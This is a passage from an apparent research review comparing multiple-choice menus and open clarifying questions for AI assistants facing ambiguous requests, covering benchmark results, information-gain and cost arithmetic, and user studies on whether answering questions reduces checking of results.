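The reward is recall on ambiguous questions and precision on clear ones. The model could do well on recall alone by always listing the maximum of five answers, or on precision alone by always giving one safe answer. The method needs only a set of correct answers for each question, so nobody has to write interpretations or clarifying questions.

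Saparina and Lapata trained the model on three ambiguous questions for every clear one. When they instead used the original data, in which most questions were clear, the model learned to give a single answer, and its full coverage on database questions fell from 74.1% to 9.2%.

Those questions come from Ambrosia, a benchmark in which models translate requests into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. For instance, in a request for horror films and thrillers with a budget of 20 million, the budget may apply to both genres or only to thrillers. The 131 ambiguous test questions have an average of 2.3 correct answers and a maximum of three. All the untrained models in the table had instructions to look for ambiguity and list up to five interpretations.

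| Model | Recall | Precision | Full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, untrained | 22.5% | 30.8% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 46.2% | 48.9% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.5% | 51.8% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.4, low effort | 45.6% | 53.2% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 50.3% | 45.7% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, trained to imitate correct lists | 68.5% | 75.6% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, trained with the two rewards | 82.4% | 77.5% | 74.1% |

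Each question had two or three interpretations, so a recall of about 50% means that GPT-5.4 typically found one of them. GPT-5.6 Sol's recall in the IBM experiment was higher, at 73%, but that task was easier because the missing options were mostly names that a model could copy from a document or an earlier message. GPT-5.4 had to notice that a phrase could attach to two different parts of a sentence.

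The trained model had an advantage because it had been trained on 1,026 ambiguous questions from the same benchmark. Its lead was much smaller on AmbiQT, another set of database questions, which it hadn't been trained on. Its full coverage there was 49.1%, compared with 38.2% for the much larger untrained Qwen3, which is still a good result for a model of its size. On Abg-CoQA, the benchmark with the Silesia question, it reached 61.0% after training on that benchmark's training questions, compared with 50.4% for the best untrained model using the same format.

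It also listed too many options. On clear Abg-CoQA questions its precision was only 40.7%, so people who asked a clear question would often have had to pick from a list. In *Probing Ambiguity*, Yin, Peng and colleagues (2026) later tested the same model on all 440 Ambrosia questions, including the clear ones. It wrote five queries every time, and about 40% of them were duplicates. It returned more distinct results than there were correct ones on 76% of the questions, and exactly the right set on 20%. This may be because the reward for recall doesn't penalize extra answers to ambiguous questions.

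Yin and colleagues propose a method that needs no training. One copy of a model states the most likely interpretation. Another copy reads it and looks for a different one that the request supports, repeating this until it finds no more or the list reaches five. The system then runs a query for each interpretation, drops any that return the same result as another, and builds a menu from the rest. For a request for "$150 wellness programs and day spas", the menu offers two results if the price applies to both, and six if it applies only to the wellness programs. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the method returned exactly the right set of interpretations for 49% of the questions. The trained model found every interpretation more often than this method when both could see the full database (82% of questions versus 76%), but less often when they could see only its structure (66% versus 70%).

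### Newer models know more than they list

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are no longer the best models available. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) tested later models in November 2026 on 90 ambiguous Ambrosia questions. With a prompt from the benchmark's authors, Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned queries for every interpretation of 26 questions (29%), and GPT-6 Sol did so for 18 (20%). A procedure that lists the interpretations and then answers each one separately raised these counts to 32 (36%) and 37 (41%). GPT-6 Sol had the best result, 54 (60%), with an older and more exhaustive method, but only 44% of the queries it returned for clear questions with that method were correct.

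These figures aren't directly comparable with the 74.1%, because the prompts and the sample of questions were different. Still, they suggest that general progress in models hasn't solved the problem.

The omissions mostly don't come from a lack of skill. When Xu and colleagues explicitly asked four models for each interpretation the models had left out, they got 49% to 66% right on Ambrosia and 72% to 94% right on a new set of 204 requests, each with one open choice about how to calculate something. One of these requests was for the average rental price per day. If one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days, averaging the daily prices gives $2.00, and dividing the average price by the average number of days gives $1.50. All four models used the first method, and only Sonnet also gave the second.

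Models most often overlooked choices that the request doesn't hint at. For example, "Who is the tallest superhero?" doesn't mention ties, but two heroes in the database used for that question share the greatest height. When a request left open whether to return one tied row or all of them, no model gave both versions in more than one case. Multiple-choice questions probably have the same weakness, since an assistant that overlooks ties when answering is unlikely to list them as an option.

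### Answering every interpretation at once

An assistant that can list the interpretations may not need to ask, because it can answer all of them in one reply and let the user pick the right one. Xu and colleagues compared this with asking a clarifying question in a simulated conversation. Answering every interpretation took 35 to 41 fewer user turns per 100 requests. The user also ended up with the right answer slightly more often, because once the assistant had shown it, there was no second attempt to get wrong. The simulated user always recognised the intended interpretation, but real users may not.

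Some ambiguous questions don't need a menu because one sentence can cover every answer. He and colleagues cite a question from AmbigQA about who took control of the Italian government in 1922. The dataset labels it ambiguous because "Benito Mussolini" and "the Fascists" are both correct, but one sentence can mention both. A menu can also include a short answer with each option. A user who asks whether "the language" descended from Common Brittonic is still spoken would read that Welsh and Breton are, and that Cornish died out and was later revived. The assistant still asks which language the user meant, but the user may already have the answer they need.

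Answering several interpretations at once, instead of asking the user to choose one, suits short answers without side effects. Three versions of a 40-page report take longer to compare than three options in a multiple-choice question. Like a multiple-choice question, this approach also leaves out any interpretation the assistant doesn't think of.

### Options that repeat each other

One way to get more options is to ask a model the same question several times and collect the different answers. Saparina and Lapata tried this with the untrained 4B model, without mentioning ambiguity to it. On Ambrosia, no question got full coverage with either five or ten attempts. On Abg-CoQA, full coverage rose from 10.6% with one attempt to 17.9% with five and 18.7% with ten. Asking once for a list of up to five answers gave 35.8%.

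The attempts are independent, so a model that strongly favours one interpretation keeps returning to it:

chance of seeing the other interpretation at least once = 1 − (share of attempts that give the favourite)^(number of attempts)

If a model gives its most common answer 90% of the time, five separate attempts have a 41% chance of producing the alternative at least once. If it gives that answer 99% of the time, the chance is 5%, and ten attempts only raise it to 10%. When a model writes a list instead, each new entry follows the earlier ones, so the model can avoid repeating them.

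Other tasks show the same advantage for lists. In *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin, Saparina and colleagues, 2025), models solved school maths problems in several ways, and solutions from separate attempts shared more wording and calculation steps than solutions written in one list. In a path-generation experiment in *The Road Less Traveled* (2025), separate attempts levelled off at 11 different paths, while asking for five or ten at a time produced 22 and 80 respectively. But lists can become repetitive too. *Ladders in Chaos* (2026) found that machine translation models that could see their earlier versions hardly repeated themselves at first but did so more and more in later rounds. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes Gemini 2.5 Pro submitting the same program as its fifth, seventh and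 eighth attempts at a coding problem.

Larger models don't automatically produce more variety. *Generation Space Size* (Yu, Jabbar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' outputs vary more for a broad prompt such as "Write an email" than for a narrow one such as "Write an email to Dan". On seven of eight measures, the smallest Qwen3 model's outputs showed this pattern more often than those of a Qwen3 model 13 times its size. All the models in that test were small, so the result may not apply to the largest ones.

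Repetition is hard to spot in the usual scores. In one of Saparina and Lapata's examples, the trained model offers five interpretations of the request about horror films and thrillers. Four of them describe horror and thriller films with a budget of 20 million in slightly different words. Two of the four corresponding queries apply the budget to both genres, and the other two apply it only to thrillers. The benchmark runs the queries, so it counts both interpretations as found, but someone choosing from the four descriptions couldn't tell which was which. Human judges considered 91.7% of the model's Ambrosia interpretations compatible with their queries, but a vague description is compatible with several queries. The 74.1% therefore probably overestimates how often users would get a usable menu.

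Yin and colleagues drop options that lead to the same result, which removes most duplicates but can also remove a real choice. Nahum and colleagues point out that the tallest building in the world may be the same whether one measures to the tip or to the highest occupied floor. The choice of measure would matter if the user then asked about the second tallest. Nahum and colleagues instead group options by meaning before counting them.

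### Listing options compared with asking an open question

Saparina and Lapata also tested whether an open question would recover more interpretations than a list. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A model lists the possible interpretations and answers (in one version it skips this step).
2. A model writes an open question meant to settle which interpretation the user has in mind.
3. A much larger model plays the users and writes every reply that different people might give.
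4. For each reply, the model from step 2 answers the original question.

They then pooled the answers and checked how often the pool contained every correct one.

| Format | Full coverage, Ambrosia | Full coverage, Abg-CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| List from the trained model | 74.1% | 61.0% |
| Open question, using the trained model throughout | 63.4% | 55.3% |
| List from the untrained model | 3.8% | 45.5% |
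| Open question, after the untrained model's list | 6.1% | 41.5% |
| Open question from the untrained model, with no list first | 8.4% | 36.6% |

With the trained model, the list did better than the open question on both benchmarks, by 14 questions out of 131 and 7 out of 123. With the untrained model on Ambrosia, the open question did better, and it did best when the model skipped the list. The untrained model's lists there were so poor that they probably misled the later steps. This reversal rests on only six questions, and it didn't happen on Abg-CoQA, where the untrained model's lists were reasonable.

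Saparina and Lapata found three sources of error in the typical failures they examined. Sometimes the open question was about the wrong thing or didn't separate the interpretations. For instance, an assistant might ask the film user which columns to show and never mention the budget. Sometimes the simulated users left out a plausible reply. And sometimes the replies or the final answers reverted to the same interpretation, so two different users would have received the same query.

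Only the badly aimed question is clearly a fault of asking openly. The other errors depend on the simulation, which leaves out the main advantage of an open question, that real users can say what they mean because they already know it, at least when a request is merely ambiguous. The simulated users had no particular meaning in mind and had to generate every reply that anyone might give, with access to the model's own list if there was one. An interpretation that neither model produced was lost, but a real user who had it in mind would have stated it. The comparison shows that a list loses fewer interpretations than a chain of further model steps, but it can't show whether a list serves people better.

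A fairer simulation would give each simulated user one meaning. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built one like this in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* because they thought counting interpretations was a poor measure of how well a model finds the one a user wants. Their simulated user reveals only the details that distinguish its meaning, and corrects the assistant after a wrong guess. On Ambrosia, GPT-5.4 eventually got 66% of the queries right without special instructions and 62% when told to ask about ambiguities. However, the paper compared asking with guessing and didn't vary whether the question came with options.

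Real users can also fail in ways the simulated ones don't. Saparina and Lapata note that someone who hasn't read the passage about Silesia may not know enough to specify the 14th century, or may reply to a suggested interpretation with just "no". A list of options helps these people if it is complete.

### More than five interpretations

The limit of five options hardly matters on Ambrosia, where no question has more than three correct answers. *ARCS* (2026), which introduces a rival benchmark, criticises Ambrosia and similar benchmarks for allowing only one ambiguity per question and for using invented or altered databases. AmbigQA uses real questions, and Saparina and Lapata report that roughly 7% of them have more than five interpretations and one has 41. Five options could cover at most 12% of those 41. Saparina and Lapata suggest that a clarifying question may work better for requests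 with so many interpretations. Products that allow only four options per question will reach their limit sooner.

Interpretations multiply quickly when a request leaves several things open. If a report could have three lengths, three kinds of reader and three sets of figures to keep, there are 27 combinations. An assistant can still cover them with three menus of three options each, if the choices are independent and it has thought of all three. When a single detail has many possible answers, such as who "the president" is, an open question is simpler because the user can type a name without the assistant having to guess it first.

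Many requests have an unknown number of interpretations. The example of shortening a report assumed four so that the arithmetic was possible. A real user might want the tone changed, a section moved to an email or half the tables turned into charts, and no benchmark could list every such wish in advance. Even Schuman and Presser's second job card, written from people's own answers, left out much of what others said. Published coverage figures describe requests with a short, known set of meanings, which suit multiple-choice questions best.

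### Adding a text box

Saparina and Lapata conclude that the best approach is probably a hybrid, a menu with a free-text option, but they didn't test it. The rescue rate, the share of people with a missing answer who type it in, gives a rough idea of how much the text box would add:

users who get their meaning across = coverage + (1 − coverage) × rescue rate

This calculation assumes that all interpretations are equally common and that everyone whose answer is listed picks it. In the 2008 election survey, the estimated rescue rate was 19%. If a text box rescued the same proportion of users whose answer wasn't listed, the share of users who give the answer they mean would rise from 50% to 60% for menus with GPT-5.4's recall on Ambrosia, and from 82% to 86% for menus with the trained model's recall. Better options would help far more people than a text box unless users became much more willing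 to type.

Saparina and Lapata acknowledge that all their comparisons between formats rely on automatic scores. They call for user studies of which format people prefer and whether that preference depends on expertise, task complexity or available time.

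## How much an answer tells the assistant and what it costs the user

A multiple-choice question that leaves out some interpretations can still be better than an open one if picking an option is much easier than typing a reply and few users want what is missing. Comparing the two formats means weighing how much an answer reduces the assistant's uncertainty against the burden on the user, in effort and wrong results. Researchers have a standard way to calculate the reduction in uncertainty, but they have mostly assumed a number for the burden on the user.

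### Counting information in bits

Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy. If the assistant assigns each interpretation a probability p, then

entropy = − sum of p × log2(p) over all interpretations

The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Suppose users who type "make this report shorter" mean one of four things, and the assistant's menu lists the first three:

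| Interpretation | Probability | Contribution to entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Cut it to one page | 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| Add a summary at the top | 0.25 | 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 |
| Remove the appendices | 0.125 | 0.125 × 3 = 0.375 |
| Merge overlapping chapters (not on the menu) | 0.125 | 0.125 × 3 = 0.375 |

The total is 1.75 bits. Expected information gain is the average amount by which a question lowers this figure:

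expected information gain = entropy before asking − average entropy after the answer

The average weights each possible answer by its probability. "Should I cut it to one page?" yields an average of 1 bit because "yes" and "no" are equally likely. "Should I merge the overlapping chapters?" yields only 0.54 bits because seven users in eight will say "no", although a "yes" would settle the matter.

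When a user picks one of k options, the assistant gains at most log2(k) bits of information. The gain can't exceed the assistant's uncertainty about which option the user would pick, and that uncertainty is greatest when all k options are equally likely. The limit is 1 bit for two options, 1.58 for three and 2 for four. Letting users select several options raises the limit. Four options, for example, allow 16 combinations, which raises it to 4 bits.

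An open answer has no such cap because there is no fixed list of replies, but it still can't remove more uncertainty than there is. The four interpretations of the report request leave only 1.75 bits of uncertainty, so a choice from a menu of all four would give the assistant as much information as any typed reply. An open answer can provide more when a request leaves more undecided. If the 27 combinations of length, reader and figures to keep are equally likely, the assistant has 4.75 bits to learn. One pick from three options supplies at most a third of that, while one typed sentence could supply all of it.

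But a typed sentence can be vague. "Just the main points" leaves two of the four interpretations open, so it gives the assistant only 0.83 bits of information. The assistant can also misread the reply and start work on something the user never asked for.

An incomplete menu has a similar problem, but the assistant can't detect it. Suppose everyone who wants the chapters merged picks "one page" as the closest option. A pick from the three-option menu then gains 1.30 bits, and one in five of the people who picked "one page" wanted something else. An assistant that never thought of merging chapters would start from 1.38 bits of uncertainty about three interpretations and conclude that the pick had removed all of it. Expected information gain covers only the interpretations the assistant has thought of, so the assistant can't use it to find out that the menu is incomplete.

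### An illustrative price list

To compare the formats, the effort of answering and the harm of a wrong result need a common unit. The following figures are illustrative and don't come from any study:

- picking an option costs the user 1
- typing an open reply costs 3, and the assistant misreads 5% of replies
- a wrong result costs 20

An open question then costs 3 + 0.05 × 20 = 4 on average. For a menu, let m be the chance that it lacks the right interpretation, and u the share of affected users who use the free-text option. Those users pay for an open reply on top of reading the menu, and the others get a wrong result:

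cost of a menu = 1 + m × (4u + 20 × (1 − u))

| Chance that the right interpretation is missing | Nobody uses the text box (u = 0) | One in five does (u = 0.2) | Everyone does (u = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.125 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.25 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 11.0 | 9.4 | 3.0 |
| **Menu stops being cheaper at** | **0.15** | **0.18** | **0.75** |

In the report example, m is 0.125, so the menu burdens users slightly less than the open question does, even if nobody types in the text box. But if the menu had left out the summary instead of the merged chapters, m would be 0.25, and the open question would be less of a burden unless at least half of the affected users typed their answer.

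The text box changes the result substantially only if many people use it. Raising its use from nobody to one user in five moves the threshold by only three percentage points. The rescue rates estimated from surveys, 2% to 42%, would put the threshold between 15% and 23%. GPT-5.4's menus on Ambrosia would have missed about half of the valid interpretations.

The result also depends on the assumed prices. If nobody uses the text box and a wrong result costs L, the menu is cheaper as long as

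m < 0.05 + 2 ÷ L

For a trivial task with L = 5, a menu can lack the right interpretation up to 45% of the time and still burden the user less than an open question, but with L = 100 the limit is 7%. As the stakes rise, the effort of answering stops mattering, and the better choice depends on whether the menu omits the right interpretation more often than the assistant misreads a typed reply. This goes against the intuition that an important decision calls for a list of options, but only if the list might be incomplete.

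The same costs determine when the assistant should guess instead of asking. Guessing "one page" would be wrong half the time and cost 10 on average. Guessing costs less than an open question only if the most likely interpretation has a probability above 80%, and less than a complete menu only if that probability is above 95%.

This arithmetic assumes that everyone whose interpretation is listed picks it, and that the options don't change what people want. Both assumptions favour the menu, as does leaving out the extra details in an open reply that might save a second question, such as who will read the report. The arithmetic also assumes that everyone can answer an open question, which favours the open format because some users have no answer ready.

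The effort assumed for picking an option may also be too low. In the experiment by Barnaby and colleagues, students took 86% as long to answer a multiple-choice question as to work out an example by hand. If picking an option took 86% as much effort as typing a reply, the threshold with no text box would fall from 0.15 to 0.07.

### Five minutes of questions

In an early experiment comparing question formats with real people, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 question participants for five minutes and then predict their decisions. Their paper, *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, calls this approach generative active task elicitation (GATE). The three tasks covered which online articles someone would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of text look like email addresses. Each participant did one task in one condition.

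| Condition | What participants did | Articles | Bread | Emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions | Answered questions such as what hobbies they enjoy and why | 31 | 31 | 19 |
| Yes/no questions | Answered questions such as whether they like reading about health | 31 | 30 | 19 |
| Concrete cases | Judged examples GPT-4 had invented, such as an article about yoga | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Written prompt | Described their preferences in a paragraph, without any questions | 30 | 30 | 26 |

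Another 61 people judged real articles from an existing collection, bringing the total to 388. Everyone then judged a new set of cases, and GPT-4 predicted those judgements from what each person had written. The main score was the increase in the probability GPT-4 assigned to the person's actual answer, accumulated over the five minutes, so formats that raised this probability sooner scored higher.

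All three question formats significantly improved predictions about articles and bread, but only concrete cases did so for email addresses. Yes/no questions led to better predictions than written prompts in every task, although the difference for bread wasn't significant. Open questions worked best for articles, where they also did significantly better than having people judge real articles.

Participants rated how mentally demanding the exchange was on a scale from 1 to 7. They generally found answering questions less demanding than writing a prompt, especially yes/no questions and concrete cases. The difference was smaller for open questions.

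Participants could type whatever they liked in every condition, so this is weaker evidence for closed questions than it looks. When GPT-4 asked whether to allow subdomains and special characters such as "+" or "_", one person answered that subdomains and underscores were fine but plus signs weren't. That reply contains more than the single bit a yes/no button could have sent. The experiment therefore supports narrow questions with room for a free reply, which is close to a menu with a text box that people use. It didn't include a menu of several interpretations.

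The study also showed that people can describe their own preferences incompletely. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", and later accepted one ending in ".edu". GPT-4 could have made the wrong prediction without misreading the first statement. People who wrote prompts about articles rated how well they had covered their preferences at 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterward.

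Li and colleagues checked whether GPT-4's questions had changed people's judgements and found no such effect. But this check, like a split-sample survey, could only detect differences between groups.

### Optimal questions and who reads the answers

GPT-4 chose its questions in that experiment without calculating what they would reveal. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, added the calculation in a system called OPEN, which they tested on news articles:

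1. A language model lists ten features that readers might care about, such as whether an article discusses science.
2. A statistical model starts with a rough estimate of how much the reader cares about each one.
3. It considers comparisons between two imaginary articles with two features each, and selects the one with the highest expected information gain.
4. The language model turns that comparison into an ordinary question with two options and an example of each.
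5. The reader picks one, the statistical model updates its estimate, and the process repeats.

With ten features there are 990 such comparisons, which is few enough to check them all. Each pick is worth at most one bit.

About 40 people in each condition answered questions for five minutes and then made 15 choices, each between two *New York Times* articles. GPT-4 predicted these choices from the transcripts far better after open questions than after two-option questions, including those selected for information gain. The statistical model, using OPEN's own questions, predicted them better still.

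How useful an answer is therefore depends on what the assistant does with it. GPT-4 made poor use of a series of picks, while the statistical model weighed them properly but couldn't process typed replies. One participant who answered open questions complained that the chatbot, a 2023 model, "did not seem to pick up on many parts of my input". Current models probably make better use of both picks and typed replies. The final test may also have favoured OPEN, since it asked people to choose between two articles, as OPEN's questions had.

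Participants rated mental demand about the same in all conditions, including with open questions. Li and colleagues had found yes/no questions easier, so the two experiments give conflicting results on whether closed questions save effort. Neither supports a particular ratio, such as 3 to 1.

In another condition, people saw the selected comparisons as bare lists of features instead of ordinary questions. Predictions were significantly worse, and one participant reported being "thoroughly confused". Expected information gain does not account for whether people understand the question.

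### Splitting the possibilities evenly

Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, give a mathematical argument for short menus. If all remaining solutions are equally likely, the most informative question with a given number of answers is the one that divides the solutions into equal groups. Adding answers can provide more information, but in the extreme case the question lists every solution and the user has to read them all. Kobalczyk and colleagues recommend a small number of answers that divide the solutions evenly, as a compromise between information and mental load.

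Their experiments give every question the same cost, so they don't test that compromise. They do test whether a model asks better questions when it chooses them by calculation. The model writes a sample of possible solutions and five candidate questions, works out which answer to each question would fit each solution, and asks the question whose answers divide the sample most evenly.

In the coding experiment, a yes/no question gave an input and an output for the program and asked whether the output was correct. An "open" question gave only the input and asked what the output should be. The table shows the percentage of programs that passed the hidden tests after four questions, on an easier benchmark (HumanEval) and a harder one (APPS).

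| Benchmark and model | Yes/no, uncalculated | Yes/no, calculated | Open, uncalculated | Open, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70.8% | 85.6% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| HumanEval, GPT-4o mini | 79.6% | 81.5% | 83.5% | 83.8% |
| APPS, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.4% | 71.3% | 69.7% | 77.3% |
| APPS, GPT-4o mini | 62.9% | 75.3% | 75.1% | 87.2% |

On APPS with GPT-4o mini, choosing yes/no questions carefully helped about as much as switching to open questions, and doing both helped most. On HumanEval, the difference between the two formats almost disappeared once the model calculated which question to ask.

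However, the open questions had an unfair advantage because no person answered them. The researchers ran the correct program on the input, which took the user no effort and produced an exact output that the assistant couldn't misread. A person would have to work out the output by hand, which the students in Barnaby and colleagues' study often got wrong. Kobalczyk and colleagues mention that people may answer incorrectly or say "I don't know", but leave both possibilities out for simplicity.

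Another of their results casts doubt on probabilities like the 0.5 for "one page". In a guessing game about animals, GPT-4o mini scored 6.8 out of 10 after ten questions with all candidates treated as equally likely, and 6.0 with the model's own probabilities. Using a model's estimates of what people mean can evidently make its questions worse.

*CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) gets its probabilities from disagreement between models. Five models answer the same request, and software groups the answers by meaning. If four agree and one differs, the entropy is 0.72 bits, which is enough for the system to consider asking. The system then writes three candidate questions, simulates a user's reply to each, has the five models answer again, and keeps the question that leaves the least disagreement. The researchers used this slow procedure to produce training data for a small model that asks a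 single question in ordinary text.

Without the step that compares information gain, fewer of the trained model's questions were about the right missing detail, with the share falling from 55% to 43% on one test set. A language model judged this by comparing each question with a reference question, so the figures don't measure whether anyone got a better answer. Experts and ordinary users mostly preferred the finished system's responses to those of other models, especially smaller ones. However, they were judging responses to other people's requests and didn't answer any questions about their own.

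Disagreement between models is a rough measure of how unclear a request is. Models also disagree when one of them has a fact wrong, and all five can make the same unstated assumption. The researchers had another model judge directly whether each request lacked important information, and its judgment conflicted with the disagreement measure for 52% of the training requests.

### Weighing the answer against the interruption

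The number of bits an answer provides doesn't depend on how much harm a wrong guess would do. An assistant may be only 50% sure that a report should use British rather than American spelling, and only 50% sure that it should reveal next year's redundancies. The answer to either question would provide one bit, but a wrong guess about the redundancies would do far more damage.

Decision theory corrects for this with the value of information, the improvement in the result that an answer is expected to bring:

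value of a question = expected value of the result after the answer − expected value of the result without asking

In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a model estimates how much the answer to each possible question would be worth, subtracts a fixed cost per question, and asks the question with the highest result if that result is positive. With the illustrative prices, a complete menu for the report would be worth 10, because half the time it would prevent a wrong guess that costs 20. Asking would cost 1. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flights and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, without tuning for each task.

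The method permits only yes/no and multiple-choice questions. To calculate a question's value, the model must consider every possible answer, and an open question has too many. Dong and colleagues present this restriction as a way to keep the computation feasible. An assistant built this way would never ask an open question, however useful the reply might be, so the good results of such methods are not evidence that users are better off with fixed options.

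Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, keep the questions and replies in free text and train the assistant to respond to prices. The assistant can answer directly, give several answers at once, or ask one question first. Its reward is

reward = accuracy − α × number of questions − β × number of words in the answer

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100. The assistant's instructions include α and β, so a developer could set them to penalize questions more heavily for an impatient user and long answers more heavily for someone listening while driving. The table shows how often models asked a question on AmbigQA at three values of α.

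| Model | Questions are free | A question costs 2 | A question costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained with prices | 55% | 43% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, only instructed | 34% | 30% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, only instructed | 24% | 34% | 50% |

The trained model asked less as the penalty for each question rose. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more, and Gemini 3 Flash changed only slightly, so stating the penalty in the instructions may not be enough to make a model ask less.

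How much the user's answer helped also varied between datasets. Always asking first raised the untrained Gemma's accuracy by 2 points on the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA, which it had to answer from memory, and by 10 points on questions about a financial document that it could consult. Asking helps little if the assistant can't give the right answer even after it understands the question.

These penalties don't account in any detail for the user's effort in replying. The penalty for a question is the same whether the reply is one word or a paragraph, and β applies only to words the assistant writes. The penalties therefore give the model no incentive to ask questions that are easier to answer. Berant and colleagues leave it to future work to infer the penalties from users' preferences or feedback.

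*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the estimate of value with a check for coding tasks. For each candidate question, a model proposes two plausible answers and writes three programs for each. The system runs all six programs on the same set of at least seven inputs. It keeps the question only if, on at least one input, most of the programs for one answer agree on an output and most of the programs for the other agree on a different one. The system therefore drops a question if its answer wouldn't change what the program does, even when the model is very uncertain about the answer.

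With at most five questions per task, this approach found many more of the questions considered necessary in the benchmark. GPT-5.5's share rose from 15% to 37%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 32% to 44%. The share of finished programs that passed the tests rose much less, from 62.5% to 64.6% for GPT-5.5 and from 56.1% to 57.3% for Gemini.

Part of the explanation may be that the models would have guessed many of the answers correctly. The check establishes that two answers lead to different programs, but not that both are likely. A question still passes if 95% of developers want the same thing, and almost all of those who answer it are interrupted needlessly. The two proposed answers could also be offered as multiple-choice options, but the researchers didn't test whether showing them to people helps.

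### Measuring effort and misreading

The studies that calculate most carefully which question to ask involve the fewest real users:

| Study | Formats it permits | Who answered the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Open, yes/no and concrete cases, all with free replies | 327 of the 388 participants answered a model or wrote a prompt; the rest judged real articles |
| Handa and colleagues | Two options; open questions for comparison | About 40 people per condition |
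| Kobalczyk and colleagues | Yes/no, and "open" requests for a program's output | A simulated player, or the correct program |
| Dong and colleagues | Yes/no and multiple choice | Simulated users |
| Berant and colleagues | One question in free text | Simulated users |
| Yang and colleagues | One question in free text | Simulated users; people only compared responses |
| Fang and colleagues | Up to five questions about a program | Answers supplied by the benchmark |

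No study here measured what a pick and a typed reply cost the same kind of user on the same request. The price list shows which measurements are missing. Written in general terms, a menu is cheaper as long as

m < (cost of an open question − cost of a pick) ÷ (u × cost of an open question + (1 − u) × cost of a wrong result)

An experiment could measure every term. Participants would bring a real task and write a private note about what they want before the assistant asks anything. The researchers would then randomly assign each participant an open question or a menu with a text box.

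Effort is the easiest part to measure. The time between the question appearing and the user sending an answer covers reading, thinking and typing, and a rating of mental demand would capture effort that takes little time. Researchers should take both measurements for phone, keyboard and voice input, since dictating a sentence may take little more effort than choosing an option.

Before starting work, the assistant would state how it understood the reply, and judges would compare that statement with the private note to measure misreading. They should separately record cases where the assistant misunderstood a clear reply, where the reply was vague, and where the user described something other than the request in the note. A better model would reduce the first kind of error, a follow-up question could fix the second, and concrete examples might prevent the third. Judges could also use the notes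 to count how often the menu lacked the right interpretation and how many of the affected users typed it instead.

These rates have to be measured fairly precisely. With the illustrative prices and no use of the text box, each percentage point added to the misreading rate raises the acceptable rate of missing interpretations by one point. Distinguishing a 5% misreading rate from a 10% rate would take about 430 replies in each of the two groups.

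The penalty for a wrong result probably varies more than any other term. If picking an option takes five seconds, the illustrative penalty of 20 corresponds to 100 seconds, which is about right for asking the assistant to redo a short text. If an agent has worked for an hour on the wrong version and the user needs an hour to repair the result, the penalty is 720. An open question would then be the better choice if the menu lacked the right interpretation more than 5.3% of the time and nobody corrected it. Researchers could time the repairs, but they would also need a penalty for errors that users never notice.

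Studies should report how much an answer tells the assistant, and how much effort it takes the user, separately for ambiguous and underspecified requests. When a request is ambiguous, as when "quarters" could mean fiscal or calendar quarters, the user can clarify in two words and a menu can easily include the right option, so open and multiple-choice questions should both do well. When a request is underspecified, such as asking for a shorter report, the user has more to type and a menu is more likely to lack the right option, and it isn't clear which problem grows faster.

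## Whether people check the result less after answering

A wrong result does the most damage when the user doesn't notice it. Suppose a user asks an assistant to shorten a report but keep the risk table, which the auditors need. The assistant asks whether the report should be one page or two, the user chooses one page, and the assistant delivers a single page without the table. Because the report is the length they chose, the user may send it on without checking for the table.

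Zheng and colleagues tested whether people check the result less after answering questions. Their experiment is the most direct evidence on this, although all its questions were multiple-choice.

### Planted faults in everyday plans

The 180 participants each handled three everyday decisions from a set of six, such as renting an apartment or booking dinner for six friends. A brief listed three requirements for each decision. The brief for buying a smart lock required installation within a week but left open whether participants would rather fit it themselves or pay someone.

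Half the participants got the assistant's plan straight away, and the other half first answered two questions about their preferences. Each question had two options that stated a benefit and a drawback, such as "Have someone fit it — but a visit charge on top". The plan then followed their answers. Where the assistant hadn't asked, the plan followed one of two prepared options, chosen at random.

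Every participant saw one plan that met all the requirements and two that each broke one. One faulty plan let the user fit the lock, as they had chosen, but the mounting bracket took two weeks to arrive. For people who had answered questions, one fault involved something the assistant had asked about and the other something it hadn't. The brief stayed on the screen, so anyone could find a fault by comparing the plan with the brief. This still wasn't easy, as only six of the 21 people in a pilot found a broken requirement, and only one found an error that contradicted the plan's sources.

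| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing the plan | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Time spent evaluating it afterwards | 81.0 seconds | 60.4 seconds |
| Plans accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Correct plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty plans whose fault the participant named | 38% | 30% |

All these differences are statistically significant except the last. People also reviewed correct plans faster after answering questions (53.3 seconds compared with 75.5), so time spent on faults they had found doesn't fully explain the gap.

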